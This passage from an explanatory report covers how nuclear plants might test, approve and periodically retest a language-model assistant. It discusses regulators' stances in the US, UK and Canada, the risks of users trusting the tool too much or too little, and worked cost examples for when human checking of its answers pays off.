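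The level for performance reflects how well a system's performance has been measured, so a system can reach a high level without performing well. The second example is PhaseNet, a conventional neural network that picks out earthquake signals. It reaches level 3 for performance because researchers had measured its recall, the share of real signals it finds, at 0.80 ± 0.05 on the relevant data. It misses about a fifth of the signals, but users know this. A diagnosis assistant known to be wrong 20% of the time could likewise earn a higher level than an untested one that is wrong 2% of the time.

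Level 4, the highest level for performance, requires measuring how well users do their own task with the system. But Steinmetz and colleagues call level 4 aspirational for most systems, say that level 1, 2 or 3 will often be the right target, and leave the choice to the user. A plant could therefore approve an assistant at level 3 without ever testing how well its engineers work with it. For a task such as finding operating limits, it would be better to require this level 4 measurement, whatever the other scores.

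The scores also depend on who assigns them. Steinmetz and colleagues recommend an expert who knows the system but concede that the criteria are partly subjective. The person who knows a commercial assistant best may work for the vendor, so a plant should at least ask for the evidence behind each level.

### What regulators require

Neither framework sets a pass mark, and *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) does not impose one on plants. The paper sets out principles shared by the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the NRC, but according to its disclaimer it represents neither requirements nor guidance.

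The three regulators classify AI systems by how much autonomy they have and how much a failure would affect safety or security. An assistant that finds operating limits has little autonomy, and people can check its output before acting on it, but an unnoticed error could do significant harm. The paper therefore calls for "a robust verification process" for such systems. Even a tool outside the safety systems can affect safety. In one of the paper's examples, AI analysis leads a plant to do less maintenance on its turbine. The turbine then trips more often, which shuts down the reactor more often and puts extra demands on its protection systems.

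A paper by CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC describes misuse and disuse quite closely, though not by those names. People may second-guess everything an AI system does, or assume it is always right and stop being an effective backup. The paper recommends guarding against complacency throughout the system's life, but doesn't specify how to measure complacency or how much is acceptable.

In the US, the binding rules are the existing ones. 10 CFR 50.59, the rule on plant changes, applies to procedure changes whether or not a language model helped draft them. Nuclear Engineering International points out that companies may want language models to take over some radiation safety work, but NRC requirements reserve certain tasks for certified professionals.

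A page that the NRC updated in November 2026 describes the current framework as "generally sufficient" for AI, with some areas that may need clarification. The page calls AI "super intelligence". According to the NRC's *Super Intelligence*, the new term follows an executive order of 29 September 2026 and covers the same technologies as the old one.

The assessment behind that conclusion found potential gaps in 71 of the NRC's more than 500 regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways to comply with the rules but aren't binding. *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) lists eight categories of gap. The two that matter most for misuse and disuse are periodic testing and monitoring, and training and human factors. The working group preferred new guidance to new rules. Dennis observed that without guidance, applicants and reviewers both struggle to judge whether an application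 is complete.

The NRC is preparing some of that guidance. Its *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops* lists a March 2026 discussion of a draft report on a trial evaluation of AI. NRC slides from May describe basing the level of scrutiny for equipment-monitoring systems on four factors, including the equipment's importance to safety and the consequences of a monitoring failure. The NRC was still developing a framework for monitoring systems that use machine learning.

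UK regulation sets goals and lets the plant choose how to meet them. A nuclear operator must show in its safety case that risks are as low as reasonably practicable. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes how regulators and companies examined two proposed uses of AI and found no fundamental conflict with this framework. Both uses involved computer vision, not language models, and the report isn't a formal regulatory position. Its suggestion to add extra protective measures during early operation, until the plant understands the risks, fits an assistant well. A trial in which staff also look up the information by hand would be such a measure.

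The Canadian CNSC's *Trilateral Principles Paper on the Deployment of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Activities* describes the joint paper as the result of an informal collaboration that began in March 2022.

| | Binding on a plant | Not binding |
|---|---|---|
| **US** | Existing regulations and licence conditions | Regulatory guides, the graded approach to equipment monitoring, the joint paper |
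| **UK** | The duty to reduce risks as low as reasonably practicable | The sandbox findings, the joint paper |
| **Canada** | Existing regulations and licence conditions | The joint paper |

Chemical plants in Great Britain are in much the same position. Their regulator for worker safety, the Health and Safety Executive, took part in the ONR project. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect people so far as is reasonably practicable, but it doesn't mention AI or prescribe a test for it.

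None of these documents explicitly requires a plant to measure whether users trust a language model too much or too little. The closest established practice is the NRC's control room guidance, which calls for testing how operators perform with the finished design. That guidance would not usually cover a language model that an engineer uses at a desk.

If a plant's safety case relies on engineers checking every limit the assistant finds, the plant may still need evidence that they do check and that the checks find errors. A procedure that requires checking is weak evidence of either. A clear explanation from the model would not be enough for the riskiest uses either. The American Nuclear Society's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* reports that regulators and companies in an international project considered explainability alone insufficient where the safety consequences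 are higher.

### What makes a result expire

A model update is the most obvious reason to test again. The vendor may replace the underlying LLM without renaming the product, so the plant's contract should require notice and time to compare the two versions. A new search method or screen also counts as an update, since either can change what engineers see.

New documents can make a correct answer wrong without any change to the model. After a power uprate, for example, an assistant that still finds the old limit gives the wrong answer. If the exam's answer key is also out of date, the exam will count that answer as correct. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC call this kind of mismatch data drift, meaning that the original data no longer represent the conditions in which people use the system.

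Staff sometimes change what they use a system for. An engineer who has had good results from document search may start asking the same assistant to diagnose pumps, which its exam didn't cover. In a similar example from the joint paper, a plant moves a fire-detection camera system from an auxiliary building to a room with safety equipment. Sorting a sample of the assistant's log by type of question would reveal new uses.

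Staff turnover affects the users' results but not the model's. If a quarter of the engineers have joined since the last test, the old catch rate describes a different group. New engineers may know less about the equipment and may never have seen the assistant make a mistake.

Changes in habit are the hardest to notice because they can happen when nothing else has changed. If engineers gradually stopped reading half of the source passages displayed beside the operating limits, the cost per 1,000 answers would rise from 760 to about 1,630 at a ratio of 175. Working by hand would then be better, even though the model would still pass its exam.

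### A schedule of retests

No study appears to have established how often a plant should repeat these measurements. The following schedule is a reasonable starting point for an assistant that 20 engineers each use about 100 times a month:

| When | What to measure | When to act |
|---|---|---|
| Every month | The error rate in 50 random answers from the log, marked by experts | Four or more errors, if the approved error rate is 2% |
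| Every month | Acceptance and checking rates for each task | A clear change in either direction |
| Every three months | Catch rate for seeded errors, and needless rejections in ordinary work | The assistant no longer beats working by hand |
| Before a change to the model, search or screen | The full exam, with some new questions | A change in the error rate or in the kinds of error |
| After such a change | A short test with users | The old checking rule no longer fits |
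| When someone joins | A short test with correct and wrong answers | The new user needs practice before working alone |
| Every year | The cost ratio, the answer key and engineers' unaided skill | Any of the assumptions behind the approval has changed |

The monthly sample is a backup and can't replace the exam. If the true error rate stays at 2%, a sample of 50 has a 1.8% chance of containing the four or more errors that raise an alarm, so a false alarm would occur about once in five years. But if the error rate triples to 6%, the chance of an alarm is only about 35% a month, and the team would take nearly three months on average to notice. After a known update, the team should run the exam before anyone relies on the new version.

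Acceptance and checking rates take almost no effort to collect and reflect changes in habits much sooner. The team should keep separate figures for each task, so that thousands of simple searches don't hide a fall in checks on operating limits. It should also tell staff what it records and avoid using the figures to punish individuals. Otherwise, engineers may open documents just to make the log look good.

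If the software can't reveal each seeded error before anybody acts on it, the test should take place in a simulator or a training session. One seeded error per 100 answers would raise the share of wrong answers from 2% to about 3%, which should change people's behaviour much less than a heavily seeded test would. Twenty engineers would together see about 60 seeded errors in three months, which is enough to measure a group catch rate of 80% to within about 10 percentage points, but not enough to measure each engineer's rate that precisely.

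Some results require action before the next test. For example, if a wrong limit reaches an approved document, the plant should suspend that use of the assistant until it knows whether the model, the search or the checks have changed.

### An update that makes the old checking rule wasteful

The earlier comparison of an 80% and a 98% model showed that a well-judged threshold can lead to disuse after the model is upgraded. A written rule can do the same, even when everyone follows it.

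Suppose an assistant suggests which team should handle each condition report about office furniture and lighting. All the figures are invented. The rule is to read the full report before accepting the suggestion, which takes three minutes and catches 90% of the errors. An error that gets through wastes an hour, because the report goes to the wrong team and comes back.

Checking is worthwhile if the time it saves exceeds the time it takes:

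error rate × share of errors caught × cost of an error > time per check

With these figures, the error rate has to be above 3/(0.9 × 60), or about 5.6%. The old model is wrong 10% of the time, so the rule makes sense. The vendor then supplies a new model that is wrong 1% of the time. For 1,000 reports, the total cost in minutes is:

| Rule | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Check every suggestion | 3,600 | 3,060 |
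| Check one in 20 at random | 5,880 | 723 |
| Check none | 6,000 | 600 |

With the new model, the old rule wastes about 41 hours per 1,000 reports compared with checking none. The rule is now a case of disuse, although nobody's behaviour or attitude has changed. A light retest for deterioration alone would pass the new model and leave the rule in place. A manager who saw from the log that staff still checked everything could easily mistake this for good practice. If staff had started skipping checks because the suggestions were now so good, the same manager might have accused them of complacency.

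The team should confirm the improvement before it relaxes the rule. If the new model made three errors in a 300-question exam, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 2.6%, still well below 5.6%. Randomly checking one suggestion in 20 would then take only about two hours more than checking none. If the plant files 1,000 such reports a month, these checks would also provide the 50 answers for the monthly sample.

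The plant shouldn't extend the new rule to reports about safety equipment. If a wrong suggestion there wasted ten hours instead of one, checking would be worthwhile at any error rate above about 0.56%, so staff should keep checking every suggestion the new model makes about this equipment. The plant should also record which model version and exam result justify each rule. If the vendor had to bring back the old model, staff would need to resume checking every suggestion about furniture and lighting the same day.
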